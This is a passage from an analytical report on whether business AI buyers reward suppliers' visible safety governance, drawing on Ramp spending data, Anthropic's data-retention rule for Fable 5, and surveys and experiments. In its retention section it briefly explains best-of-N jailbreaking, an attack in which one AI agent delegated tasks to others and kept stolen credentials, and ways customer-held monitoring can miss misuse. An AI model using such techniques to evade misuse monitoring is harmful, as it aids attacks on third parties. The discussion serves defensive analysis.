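| October | 44.8% | 40.6% |

Anthropic kept the customers it had gained, but growth in its share slowed to about a percentage point a month in the summer and almost stopped in August and September. If the refusal had kept persuading more businesses that Anthropic was reliable, its share should have risen quickly for longer. The slowdown fits better with a product that had already reached most of its eager customers, perhaps with help from a burst of publicity in March.

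### New models and coding tools

Anthropic had better products to sell in early 2026 than a few months before. It released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February, about three months after Opus 4.5 (Anthropic, 2026). Its share of businesses started growing faster after the release of Opus 4.5 and made its first record gain in the month Opus 4.6 came out.

VentureBeat attributes much of the growth to one product, Claude Code, which writes and edits software with little supervision. It cites an estimate that Claude Code was producing 4% of all public code changes on the code-sharing site GitHub, twice its share a month earlier. At Uber, the share of engineers using AI coding tools rose from 32% to 84% within months. The company spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months, largely on Claude Code and a rival, Cursor. Engineers who use a tool that heavily mostly do so because it helps them work.

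Coding also brings in most of the money. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, calculates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers. These businesses are mostly venture-backed technology, finance and technical-services firms.

Anthropic's S-1 supports the same explanation. It states that model versions less than six months old brought in more than 80% of third-quarter revenue. Customers evidently want the newest model, so a supplier that stopped releasing good ones would soon have little to sell.

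But the 80% figure doesn't show that trust was unimportant. A hospital that chose Claude because it admired the refusal would also move to the next version when it came out, and its spending would count as revenue from a new model. To separate loyalty to the company from demand for the model, researchers would have to see what customers do when a rival briefly has the better product.

### From engineers to everyone else

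A product that spreads from enthusiasts to other users can grow rapidly without news coverage. According to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026), Anthropic's biggest spenders in December were technology companies that mostly paid to build Claude into their own systems. Once engineers use a tool, colleagues in sales or finance see it and ask for it too.

The timing of first purchases fits this pattern, since the shift among new buyers was under way more than a month before the refusal. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) shows that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in early January among businesses buying AI for the first time. By February, Anthropic was winning about 70% of head-to-head contests with OpenAI for these buyers.

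Most of Anthropic's growth in January came from firms that added Claude while keeping ChatGPT. *Anthropic's breakout month* (Ramp, 2026) found that 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. Each company lost about 4% of its business customers a month, so OpenAI wasn't losing them unusually fast.

By the spring, the share of Anthropic's customers that didn't pay OpenAI had risen from about a fifth to a third. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that 52% of the firms paying either company paid both. Combined with the April shares of 34.4% and 32.3%, this implies that about 23% of all businesses on Ramp paid both, or about two-thirds of Anthropic's customers.

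Some of those firms may have dropped OpenAI over the Pentagon, while others were new buyers who never had it. Ramp says that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI supplier, but this figure doesn't separate switches before the refusal from those after it. Comparing OpenAI's monthly cancellation rate in March and April with January's 4% would be more informative. A firm that objected strongly to OpenAI's conduct would presumably have stopped paying it, and most of Anthropic's customers hadn't.

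### OpenAI's conduct and free publicity

Some people who moved to Claude were mainly angry with OpenAI. Axios reports that critics on social media pointed to OpenAI's Pentagon deal and to a $25 million donation by its president, Greg Brockman, to a pro-Trump political group. Anthropic was the obvious alternative for people leaving ChatGPT in protest, whatever they thought of Anthropic's safety rules.

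OpenAI had announced limits similar to those Anthropic had insisted on, so a customer who cared only about the written restrictions had little reason to switch. The people who did switch may have trusted Anthropic more to keep its restrictions, since it had just accepted a penalty for insisting on them. They may also have disliked OpenAI's timing or Trump's attack on a "Radical Left AI company". Only the first motive fits the idea that a refusal signals reliability.

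The dispute also gave Claude a great deal of publicity. A chief executive who had barely heard of Claude in January would have seen it in the news for weeks. Suppose 100 firms bought Claude because of the dispute, 80 because they had just learned of it and 20 because the refusal made them trust Anthropic more. The refusal would have caused all 100 sales, but only the 20 would be part of a governance premium, because a careless supplier could win customers like the other 80 through any dispute that drew enough attention.

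### A matter of taste?

Kharazian, the economist who runs the index, thinks performance and price don't fully explain Anthropic's rise. In Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?*, published soon after the refusal, he compared Claude Code with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. He judged the two roughly comparable and Codex cheaper, yet Anthropic had more demand than its computers could serve. He tentatively suggested that Anthropic had become "cool". After the backlash against OpenAI, the singer Katy Perry and Senator Brian Schatz had both announced that they were using Claude. He wrote that choosing an AI company might be turning into "a signal of identity", like the message bubble colour that identifies iPhone owners.

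This is the most direct support in Ramp's data for the idea that customers rewarded the refusal. But it depends on the two products being equally good, and a benchmark score may miss what programmers like about a tool. The price difference also wasn't consistent. In late September, firms that track their AI use through Ramp paid Anthropic an average of $0.73 per million tokens and OpenAI $0.80. Four weeks later, they paid Anthropic $0.61 and OpenAI $0.46. These averages mix cheap and expensive models, so they can't show that buyers paid extra for governance in either month.

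Even if Kharazian is right that Claude is fashionable, that doesn't mean buyers trust it to handle patient records. A start-up may choose Claude because its founders want to be seen using it, but a bank's risk department has to record its reasons and would struggle to defend that one to an examiner.

Kharazian himself warned readers not to treat Anthropic as the definitive leader when it took the lead in the April figures, and he listed three problems. Anthropic, like OpenAI, earns more when customers buy more tokens, which gives it a reason to steer them towards expensive models. Customers had also suffered outages, usage limits and disappointing results. And an update to the model had tripled the cost of any prompt containing an image. He added that switching to Codex cost very little.

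By November he was describing Anthropic's rise in more ordinary terms, as a strong coding tool followed by a popular agent for a wider public. He predicted that SpaceX's AI business, formerly xAI, could follow the same path. Its share of businesses on Ramp had risen by 2.2 points in October, to 6.3%. His explanation for that rise doesn't mention safety commitments, so in his view a supplier can grow quickly without them.

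In Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?*, he also took the spring figures to show that businesses had "shrugged off" the government's supply-chain-risk designation. That seems true of Ramp's customers as a group. It doesn't contradict Anthropic's sworn statements about paused deals, because a few large companies with federal contracts can hold back while thousands of small firms sign up.

### OpenAI's recovery

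Because OpenAI had new products that developers liked, the third quarter came close to testing customers' loyalty, which the S-1 figure does not do. Between July and September, OpenAI's share of businesses rose by 0.9 percentage points and Anthropic's by 0.3. Kitson reports that Kharazian attributed the difference to the appeal of OpenAI's latest products to developers and to the high price and data-retention rule of Anthropic's Fable model. In July's figures, Fable 5 accounted for 11.4% of businesses' spending on tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 23%.

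Anthropic didn't lose ground in the number of customers, so the recovery was only relative. Spending moved much more. OpenAI's share of token spending fell from 44.2% in the week ending September 25 to 35.1% in the week ending October 23. Single weeks are noisy, and these figures come from a smaller group of firms that use Ramp's token-tracking product. For October as a whole, Kharazian reports that token spending grew by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic.

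Businesses that pay both OpenAI and Anthropic can shift work between them without cancelling anything, and they seem to do so whenever products or prices change. OpenAI's sales to businesses also remained large. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, put its third-quarter revenue at $10 billion, more than half of it from businesses. Any loyalty to Anthropic that the refusal created was too weak to stop customers from giving OpenAI more work when they liked its products.

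### Were regulated buyers among the new customers?

In Ramp's March figures, Anthropic led OpenAI by 63% to 54% in information, the sector that includes software, by 52% to 46% in finance, and by 47% to 44% in professional services. OpenAI led in every other sector that Ramp tracked, including health care.

Adoption by industry fits the account in which Claude spread from technical users better than the one in which regulated buyers rewarded Anthropic's governance. Anthropic led in finance, but financial firms also buy more AI of every kind. In March, 68% of them paid for AI, compared with 77% of technology firms. Among firms that paid for any AI, about 76% in finance and 82% in technology paid Anthropic, so finance resembled technology. In health care, which is also heavily regulated, Anthropic trailed.

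The Ramp figures for finance are weak evidence either way. Ramp's "finance" category includes venture-backed start-ups that buy software much as other start-ups do. The figures also cover only one month, so they can't show whether finance firms moved towards Anthropic after February 26.

The speed of the March jump is another reason to doubt that regulated buyers drove it. If the refusal persuaded a large bank's risk department in early March, the bank's reviews could delay the first payment until the summer or later. Most firms that started paying within weeks could buy without a long review or had finished one before the refusal. By the time slower buyers could have followed, Anthropic's growth on Ramp had almost stopped. The Ramp data don't rule out an effect among big banks, because most of them probably aren't in the sample.

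A better test would follow the same firms from the autumn of 2025 to the end of 2026 and compare Anthropic's gains among regulated and unregulated ones. If its share rose from 30% to 42% among small banks and insurers, and from 30% to 38% among accountants and retailers that had bought AI at a similar rate beforehand, the extra gain among the regulated firms would be 4 points. A researcher would then have to check the months before the refusal. If Anthropic's share had already been growing one point a month faster among the regulated firms, four months of that trend would explain the whole difference.

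Similar starting shares matter because adoption can't grow as fast in a sector where most firms already have Claude as in one where few do. Software firms would make a poor comparison group for this reason and because they benefit most from better coding tools. The researcher could further reduce the influence of coding by looking only at what legal, compliance and customer-service departments spend. Ramp has recently begun to track spending by department.

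The study should group firms with federal contracts separately, since the designation gave them another reason to avoid Anthropic. It should also run for at least a year, to allow for slow reviews, and include large institutions that Ramp doesn't cover. Anthropic and OpenAI have sales records for those institutions, and the cloud companies have many of the rest.

Even a clear extra gain among regulated buyers would not show that the refusal caused it. Anthropic might have released a product for banks in the same month, or hired more people to sell to them. A researcher would want to see the notes that buyers wrote when they chose a supplier, before anyone asked them whether they admired the refusal. If the buyers wrote mostly about accuracy, price and data terms, the refusal probably had little to do with the sale.

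## What happens when a supplier's safety rules burden regulated buyers?

A bank could admire Anthropic for defying the Pentagon without giving anything up, because it had no plans to build autonomous weapons. In June 2026, however, Anthropic introduced a safety rule that burdened its customers. Any organisation that wanted to use Fable 5, Anthropic's best public model, had to let Anthropic or a cloud provider keep its conversations with the model for 30 days. Many regulated firms found this hard to accept, and within three months Anthropic announced a replacement for the rule.

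### The 30-day rule

The rule took effect on June 9, the day Anthropic released Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the rule covers every prompt and answer from Fable 5, its restricted counterpart Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability. It changed things only for organisations that had arranged zero data retention, whether they bought Claude from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

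Anthropic wanted the data because some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. If each version has a 1% chance of working, 300 versions have about a 95% chance that at least one works. Software can detect this pattern in a month of stored traffic, but not if it deletes each request after checking it.

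Hackers can also divide a campaign into tasks that each look harmless. In *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, Pogorelec (2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

Anthropic promised not to train models on the stored conversations. Its staff couldn't read them by default, but a few approved reviewers could if an automated system flagged something, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. The company deleted the data after 30 days unless a system had flagged it or the law required a copy. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that Anthropic could keep flagged material for up to two years.

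These protections still leave the supplier with a copy of the hospital's data that a thief could steal or a court could demand, which zero data retention would prevent. According to the same article, a court in The New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI in 2025 to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said customers with zero data retention were unaffected because it had never had their data.

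A regulated firm that lets a new company hold its data may have to notify its customers and amend their contracts. Some firms must follow rules about who may read certain records, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, so even one approved reviewer at Anthropic could be a problem.

Anthropic's zero-retention arrangements, according to its standard description of them, already let the company store material when it needed to obey the law or combat misuse. With Fable 5, it began storing everything.

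*How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), from the research firm Forrester, warned clients that the rule overrode their existing agreements and that they couldn't opt out. They could keep zero retention only by staying on older models.

### Who stayed away?

The day after Fable 5 launched, Microsoft told its employees not to use it for work, although Microsoft sells the model to its cloud customers, according to Mentat's *Zero, with an asterisk* (2026). The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models' reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it would have had to expose its private questions. Neither is a regulated buyer in the way a bank or hospital is.

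The main evidence about banks and hospitals comes from Anthropic, which wrote in September that many customers, especially in regulated industries, had found it difficult to use models with retention. Companies rarely volunteer that customers dislike a product rule, though Anthropic was announcing a solution when it admitted this. Wells Fargo said in the same announcement that the new system was "exactly what we asked for", so it evidently wanted something other than the June rule.

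Public endorsements were a poor guide to what buyers wanted. At the launch, Stripe's security chief praised Anthropic for "setting a strong standard" on data handling and retention, in a statement reproduced in Hacker News' *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*. In September, Stripe welcomed a design that would keep the logs in its own Amazon account. The statements are compatible, but a buyer who relied on the first would have had little idea that Stripe valued keeping the logs in its own account.

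*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that Anthropic acknowledged two risks of the rule in an August risk report: customers used to zero retention would dislike it, and it could hurt Anthropic's business if rivals didn't adopt one too. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's S-1 also discusses Fable's retention problem. Mowshowitz lists it among several reasons for disappointing third-quarter growth, such as customers' dislike of recent Opus models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra.

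Nobody has published figures for the sales Anthropic lost because of the rule. Fable 5's high price and the 19 days in June when no customer could use it could also have reduced sales. Comparing customers' spending before and after September 1, when Anthropic began to exempt eligible customers, would help isolate the rule's effect. Suppose Fable's share of spending rose from 10% to 25% among exempted customers and from 30% to 33% among customers who had never had zero retention. Both groups could buy Fable 5.1, which came out at almost the same time, so the exemption would probably account for about 12 points of the exempted customers' 15-point rise. Anthropic and the cloud companies have the records to make this comparison.

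### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

The replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets customers keep the stored conversations in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for stolen credentials and for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and send alerts to the customer. Customers can separately choose to use their own storage, their own encryption keys and a review process that doesn't involve Anthropic's staff.

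| | June rule | Interim exemption | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with all options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the conversations for monitoring | Anthropic or the cloud provider | Nobody | The customer, in its own cloud account |
| Who reviews alerts from stored data | Approved reviewers | Nobody, since there are no stored data | The customer's staff |
| Monitoring across requests | Yes | No | Yes |

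Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud provider to store, read, write and move the data. Storage should be cheap. Ten billion tokens of text, roughly 40 gigabytes, would cost about a dollar a month to store at 2.5 cents a gigabyte. Processing the same text at Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens would cost at least $100,000.

Staff are likely to cost far more than storage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns security teams at regulated firms that the alert queue is "now yours to staff". If a bank gets 20 alerts each working day and an analyst who costs $75 an hour spends half an hour on each, the bank pays about $190,000 a year. The bank may still prefer to review the alerts itself, because its own analysts have permission to read the records and can check whether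 a suspicious job was authorised.

Large banks influenced the design through the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Citi and Bank of America. Eight members worked with Anthropic on who would hold the data and the keys and when a person could look at the data. US bank regulators have suggested this kind of joint negotiation. Smaller customers, which lacked the power to demand this design, can now use it.

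Until the system was ready, Anthropic offered eligible customers zero retention on Fable. *Covered Models* restricts this exemption to customers' "own internal business applications", so a hospital might get it for a tool its staff use but not automatically for a product it sells to other hospitals. Anthropic can change or withdraw the exemption, and customers without it must still accept 30-day retention by default.

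Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026) reports that the first customers received the new system in November. Anthropic also opened a public beta. According to Pogorelec, a suspected threat produces a "Safety Case", which the customer's security team can load into its usual monitoring software. The case contains no prompts or answers. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud provider runs the monitoring and the data stay in its environment. Customers on Microsoft Foundry were still waiting for access.

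### Did Anthropic back down?

Much of the press described Anthropic's change to its data retention policy as a retreat. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributes the change to "enterprise pushback", and *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) calls it a softening.

Competition may also have hurried Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already testing a similar system, Private Safety Processing, with customers in August. News of Anthropic's plan broke a day after OpenAI announced its own. But Anthropic had consulted more than 100 customers by September 1, so it had probably begun work before then.

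The interim exemption is the best evidence of a retreat. Anthropic had argued that checking each interaction separately and then discarding it was "not sufficient" to catch sophisticated misuse. Zero retention works this way, yet Anthropic allowed it for some customers from September and extended the exemption to the newer Fable 5.2 in November. Anthropic could reply that it chose these customers, still checks each request as it arrives, and can withdraw the exemption if someone abuses it. Those limits reduce the danger, but a thief could still steal an employee's login, even at a carefully chosen bank.

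Sending alerts to the customer also weakens the monitoring in some cases. A bank would want to stop an outsider using a stolen login, but it may be slower to act on an alert about one of its own profitable teams. OpenAI itself planned to receive a narrow safety signal about each suspicious pattern, without the conversation. Separate storage might also make it harder to recognise an attacker who spreads a campaign across ten companies, leaving few traces at each.

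The Stack emphasises instead that customers must still store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor. On this reading, Anthropic kept the safety measure and gave up only custody of the data, which it didn't need. The change could improve safety if it brings more customers under monitoring. Suppose only 40% of regulated firms would have accepted the June rule, and it would have caught 90% of serious misuse at those firms. If misuse is equally common at all regulated firms, the rule would have caught 36% of the total. A weaker system that 90% of firms accept would catch 63%, even if it caught only 70% of the misuse at those firms.

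That comparison assumes that the firms that refused switched to an equally capable rival model without such monitoring. If they instead stayed on an older Claude model that is worse at hacking, their refusal might have left everyone else safer.

The permanent system therefore looks like a better design if it detects misuse nearly as well as the June rule did. The temporary exemption did relax the rules. As of August, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had published an independent audit of its design, so customers had to rely on the companies' own claims about how well the monitoring would work.

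### Whose safety were buyers asked to pay for?

The June rule mainly protected third parties, such as companies that a hacker might attack with Claude's help. The customer took on most of the burden, in the form of extra legal work and the risk of a leak. The customer also gained some protection, since the monitoring could reveal a stolen login.

Suppose storing a hospital's conversations with Anthropic creates a 0.1% chance each year of a leak that would cost the hospital $50 million, an expected loss of $50,000 a year. The hospital also spends $200,000 a year on the necessary contracts and checks, and expects to save $20,000 a year because the monitoring catches stolen logins. It should accept the rule only if Fable 5 is worth at least $230,000 a year more to it than the older Claude model it can use with zero retention. This calculation excludes the benefit to strangers, unless the hospital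 chooses to pay for it.

The episode counts against the simplest version of the commercial claim, that regulated buyers favour whichever supplier takes the most visible care. Anthropic adopted a prominent safety measure, and the buyers who supposedly value safety most became less willing to use the model. They may still have valued the measure's purpose, since several firms praised much the same monitoring once they could keep the data themselves, although Anthropic chose which statements to publish. These buyers seem willing to accept some measures that protect third parties, provided the measures don't make the buyers themselves less safe.

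The rule may also have weakened any trust that Anthropic had earned by refusing the Pentagon, because a supplier that sticks to its safety rules won't necessarily stick to its customers' terms. A hospital was supposed to conclude from the refusal that Anthropic would honour its contract, including the data terms. Four months later, Anthropic imposed different data terms on anyone who wanted its best model. It didn't break its promises about older models, but a hospital planning a five-year project now had reason to ask whether its terms would change with the next release.

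### A restricted model and a suspended one

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview placed a different burden on buyers. In April 2026 the company gave the model to about 50 partners in Project Glasswing, its programme to let defenders find software flaws before attackers could. In June it extended access to about 150 more organisations, including some in health care and utilities, according to the blog post *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). Forrester puts the total at 150.

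A partner such as FIS, which supplies technology to financial institutions, could test the models against its own systems, while a regional bank outside the programme had to wait. Most of this burden ended when Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. The wait is weak evidence of how buyers value caution, because the excluded banks couldn't have bought Mythos Preview even if they had admired Anthropic for restricting it.

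The third burden came from the US government. On June 12, three days after Fable 5's launch, an export-control order on foreign nationals' access led Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone until July 1. Fortune (2026) discusses reports that Amazon, an investor in Anthropic that also sells rival models, had raised concerns about Fable with the White House.

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used the suspension as a natural experiment, comparing 297 developers who had used Fable 5 on GitHub with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable. The study measured the share of their proposed code changes that were added to a project within seven days. This share was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5 (95% confidence interval –1.4 to +4.3), so any benefit was too small to detect. The measure is rather insensitive because developers approved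 almost all of their own changes.

Fable 5 appeared in 82% of these developers' Claude-labelled changes before the suspension and in 27% afterwards. Most of them had switched to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic also makes, so the drop may not reflect lost trust in the company. Free use of Fable 5 on many subscriptions was also due to end on June 22, so developers who came back in July may have faced an extra charge. Hua identified the models from Claude's own labels, so the figures can't show how many developers tried OpenAI's or Google's models.

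The suspension is also weak evidence about safety commitments because a government order cut off every customer at once, so nobody chose to stay away during those 19 days. A bank that later reduced its use of Fable 5 might have done so because it feared another interruption, whatever it thought of Anthropic's safety rules. To learn more, a researcher would have to find customers who could have returned on the same terms but didn't, and ask them why.

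## What do surveys, experiments and older markets show about paying for visible standards?

Sales records rarely show why a customer chose a supplier. Researchers can learn more by asking people what they would pay, or by running experiments that change only one feature of a product. Most such studies of AI cover individual users. They suggest that trust and good information affect people's choice of product more than the amount they pay. Older markets add evidence from real purchases, including cases where a visible standard attracted the firms buyers had most reason to avoid.

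### An experiment with AI lemons

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) turned Akerlof's used-car problem into an experiment with 330 people recruited online. Each participant made 30 decisions about whether a patch of skin looked cancerous, whether to approve a loan or whether a hotel review was fake. They could answer themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, or "lemons", 15%. Each correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten cents. New systems replaced the old ones after each decision, so nobody could stick with a good one.

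Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the group. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw a label with each system's accuracy in tests. This accuracy was high for all the good systems and a third of the lemons. The first three columns of the table follow from this design. The last column shows how much more participants with labels earned than those without.

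| Lemons among the ten systems | Chance that a system with a good label is a lemon | Expected accuracy when choosing among good labels | Extra coins per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 81% | 36 |
| 6 | 33% | 65% | 24 |
| 9 | 75% | 34% | 8 (not statistically significant) |

The label was most useful when lemons were fairly rare. With three lemons, it added about 1.2 correct answers in every ten. With nine, most systems with a good label were still lemons, and participants would usually have done better answering for themselves.

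With the label, people handed over about as many decisions to AI as before but chose better systems. A final group of 30 people, choosing among nine lemons and one good system, also saw the quality of each system's training data, so they could identify the good one with certainty. They still handed over only 57.7% of their decisions, losing an average of 147 of the 810 coins they could have expected. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons.

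This implies that credible information about quality would help an AI company mostly by winning customers from rivals, and less by attracting people who avoid AI. The experiment doesn't show what the company should charge, because no participant paid for a system. Participants also learned after every decision whether the answer was right. A bank gets such feedback about a model's ordinary mistakes but very little about its supplier's governance.

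### What users say they would pay for data protection

Zou (2026) estimated prices in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. In June 2026, 1,999 US users of AI assistants each made six choices between two imaginary subscription plans and could refuse both. The plans differed in monthly price and in whether people reviewed users' conversations, whether the company trained its models on those conversations and whether the answers contained sponsored content.

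Zou estimated how much each feature changed the chance that someone would choose a plan, then divided that by the effect of an extra dollar. Keeping human reviewers out was worth $11.20 a month, more than half the price of a $20 subscription. Avoiding sponsored answers was worth $6.46, and keeping conversations out of training was worth $2.97. Keeping reviewers out was worth $15.24 for highly sensitive tasks and $9.45 for tasks that weren't sensitive.

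If businesses feel the same way, this helps explain why many disliked Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, which let approved staff read flagged conversations. But all three features protect the buyer, and Zou didn't ask what people would pay for a model that is less useful to a hacker attacking someone else.

The dollar amounts probably overstate what people would really spend, since respondents didn't have to pay. More than 80% said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. The estimates also leave out the choices in which people refused both plans, so they describe people who would buy some plan anyway.

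About 60% of users didn't know whether their assistant's developer trained on their conversations. After Zou adjusted for other user characteristics, those who did know used an average of 0.34 more privacy tools, such as temporary chats or history deletion. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was linked to 0.17 more tools, so a two-point difference in concern matters about as much as knowing the policy, although Zou concludes that knowledge matters more than concern. A buyer still has to know about a data policy to reward it.

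The survey also asked which AI companies' products people trusted, about four months after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. Among people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59% put Claude higher. Among Claude's users, 76% placed it in their top three, but only 41% of people who had heard of it and never used it did. Among non-users of ChatGPT, 54% placed ChatGPT in their top three, and 60% of Gemini's non-users did the same for Gemini.

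If the refusal had given Claude a wide reputation for trustworthiness, non-users should have ranked it higher than this. Zou has no earlier survey for comparison, so the refusal may still have improved a reputation that was even weaker in January. Zou, who works at Profound, thinks people come to trust Claude by using it, but accepts that the survey can't rule out that people start using Claude because they already trust it.

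### Does trust raise the price?

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) examined separately whether people would pay anything for an AI agent and how much they would pay. The 289 US adults surveyed each evaluated nine tasks, such as booking travel or interpreting symptoms, for 2,601 evaluations in total. The median offer was $10 as a single payment or $5 a month, and roughly 30% of the offers were zero.

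Each extra point of trust in the agent, on a five-point scale, was associated with 1.45 times the odds of making a single payment and 1.52 times the odds of paying monthly. About 71% of the single-payment offers were above zero. From that baseline, one more point of trust would correspond to about a 78% chance of paying.

Among people who would pay something, those with more trust didn't offer significantly more. The amount was more clearly linked to expected savings. Each extra point on the expected-savings scale went with a one-time payment about 17% larger, or a monthly payment about 15% larger.

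Trust can raise what people will pay even when the average payment doesn't rise, because it can also bring in new customers who pay little. Suppose one person would pay $10 for a service and another nothing. If more trust raises the first offer to $12 and the second to $2, both people value the service more, but the average among those who pay falls from $10 to $7.

Wheeler and colleagues also asked about trust in an agent to do a particular task. A person can trust an AI agent to book a flight without knowing which company built it or how that company would respond to a bad safety test result. Their result is therefore a reason to check whether visible governance attracts more customers, as well as whether it lets companies charge more, but it isn't an estimate of either effect.

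### What do corporate buyers say?

All these participants answered for themselves. A bank's procurement department has a larger budget and a regulator to satisfy, so it might choose differently. There seems to be no independent public survey in which corporate AI buyers rank safety against performance and price, and most of the available figures come from vendors.

The largest set of interviews comes from G2, which runs a software-review site and sells services to software vendors. Garg's *Proof Before Premium* summarises 588 interviews with business professionals about AI pricing. Of the 558 who discussed paying extra, 66% would accept only a modest premium, and only with a good justification. Another 14% would pay more for clearly superior AI, and 14% called any premium a dealbreaker.

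The premium in these interviews seems mostly to be what a software vendor charges for adding AI to its product, not the extra amount a buyer would pay to use Anthropic instead of OpenAI. The 66% also isn't purely a figure about buyers, because many of the interviewees sell AI. In one part of the analysis, G2 could classify the pricing views of 151 buyers and 160 vendors. The report doesn't give the dates or countries of the interviews.

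G2 also sorted people's stated reasons for spending on AI. Efficiency accounted for 64%, measurable financial or business results for 31%, and accuracy and quality for 5%. Safety had no category of its own, but Garg mentions reduced risk as one kind of business result, so a bank that bought a safer tool to avoid fines could be in the 31%. The figures suggest that safety is rarely the main reason to buy AI. They are weak evidence of how a bank chooses between two suppliers once it has decided to buy.

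*AI Governance* (Sanders, 2026), a blog article from the governance-software company Credo AI, claims that 67% of corporate buyers now refuse to buy without proof of AI governance. Sanders attributes this figure to "market research shared in" a Gartner market guide. Monitaur, another vendor, dates the guide to November 4, 2025, in its *Article Summary of 2025 Gartner Market Guide for AI Governance Platforms* (2025).

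Sanders doesn't say who did the research, how many buyers took part or what they were asked. Until someone produces the original survey, the 67% shouldn't count as evidence. The same article includes estimates that deals will close 30–40% faster and that win rates will be 25% higher. The summary line under the headline gives the first figure as just 40%. Both estimates come from Credo AI's own framework for calculating the return on governance, and the company has an obvious interest in a high return.

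Another reason for caution is that the guide covers governance platforms, which help a business control the AI it uses. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) describes features such as automatic policy enforcement and records for auditors. A bank could buy such a platform and use it to supervise whichever model was cheapest.

Even a reliable 67% wouldn't establish that buyers pay extra. If a bank rejects every supplier without the right documents and then takes the lowest bid from the rest, the documents let a supplier compete but don't raise the price it can charge. They would bring in extra business only as long as some serious competitors lacked them.

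Suppliers don't seem to feel much urgency. In *AI Vendor Race*, a Gartner research note, Lee (2026) reports that technology chief executives rank AI security and risk lowest among their urgent strategic priorities. That would be surprising if two-thirds of their customers refused to buy without proof of governance, although some executives may think they have already dealt with them. Lee advises executives to add guardrails to remove buyers' objections and shorten the sales process.

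*Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) draws on interviews with vendors about a factsheet for AI products sold to local governments. The researchers asked whether such documents build trust or speed up evaluation.

A better survey of corporate buyers would adapt Zou's method. Researchers could ask procurement, legal and security staff to choose between two contracts that differ in price, accuracy, audit rights, data terms and the supplier's public record. If a record of refusing to relax a safety rule made people 2 percentage points more likely to choose a contract, and a 1% discount made them 1 point more likely, the record would be worth about 2% of the price. The researchers should also include contracts in which the supplier's safety rules block some uses, because buyers who approve of such rules in principle may still object to losing those uses.

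### Certificates for good management

Manufacturers have long faced a similar problem, since customers can't easily see how carefully a distant factory works. ISO 9000, a family of quality-management standards introduced in 1986, partly addresses this. An outside auditor certifies that a company has documented procedures and follows them, but doesn't rate its products.

Ann Terlaak and Andrew King followed US factories over 11 years in *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard* (2006). Factories grew faster after they obtained the certificate, and improvements in their operations didn't explain the faster growth. The effect was larger where buyers had more trouble learning about suppliers. We would expect this if the certificate worked as a signal, because buyers who can inspect a factory themselves don't need a certificate to judge it.

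*The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States* compares listed manufacturers with similar firms between 1987 and 1997. The manufacturers performed better financially than the similar firms after deciding to seek their first certificate. Three years after certification, the difference was statistically significant for every comparison group the researchers used, though its size and exact timing varied between groups.

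Neither study could assign certificates at random. A well-run company that expects to grow may seek a certificate to win large customers it is already pursuing, in which case some of its later growth would have happened without the certificate. Comparing a factory with its own past, or with firms of similar size and profitability, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Dick reviewed research on the later ISO 9001 standard and concluded that lower waste is the benefit one can safely attribute to certification itself. This seems to conflict with Terlaak and King's finding that operations didn't explain the growth, but both could be right if the certificate attracts customers and the work of obtaining it also saves some material. The studies measure growth, profits or waste, and a factory can improve on all three without raising its price.

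### Good conduct and government contracts

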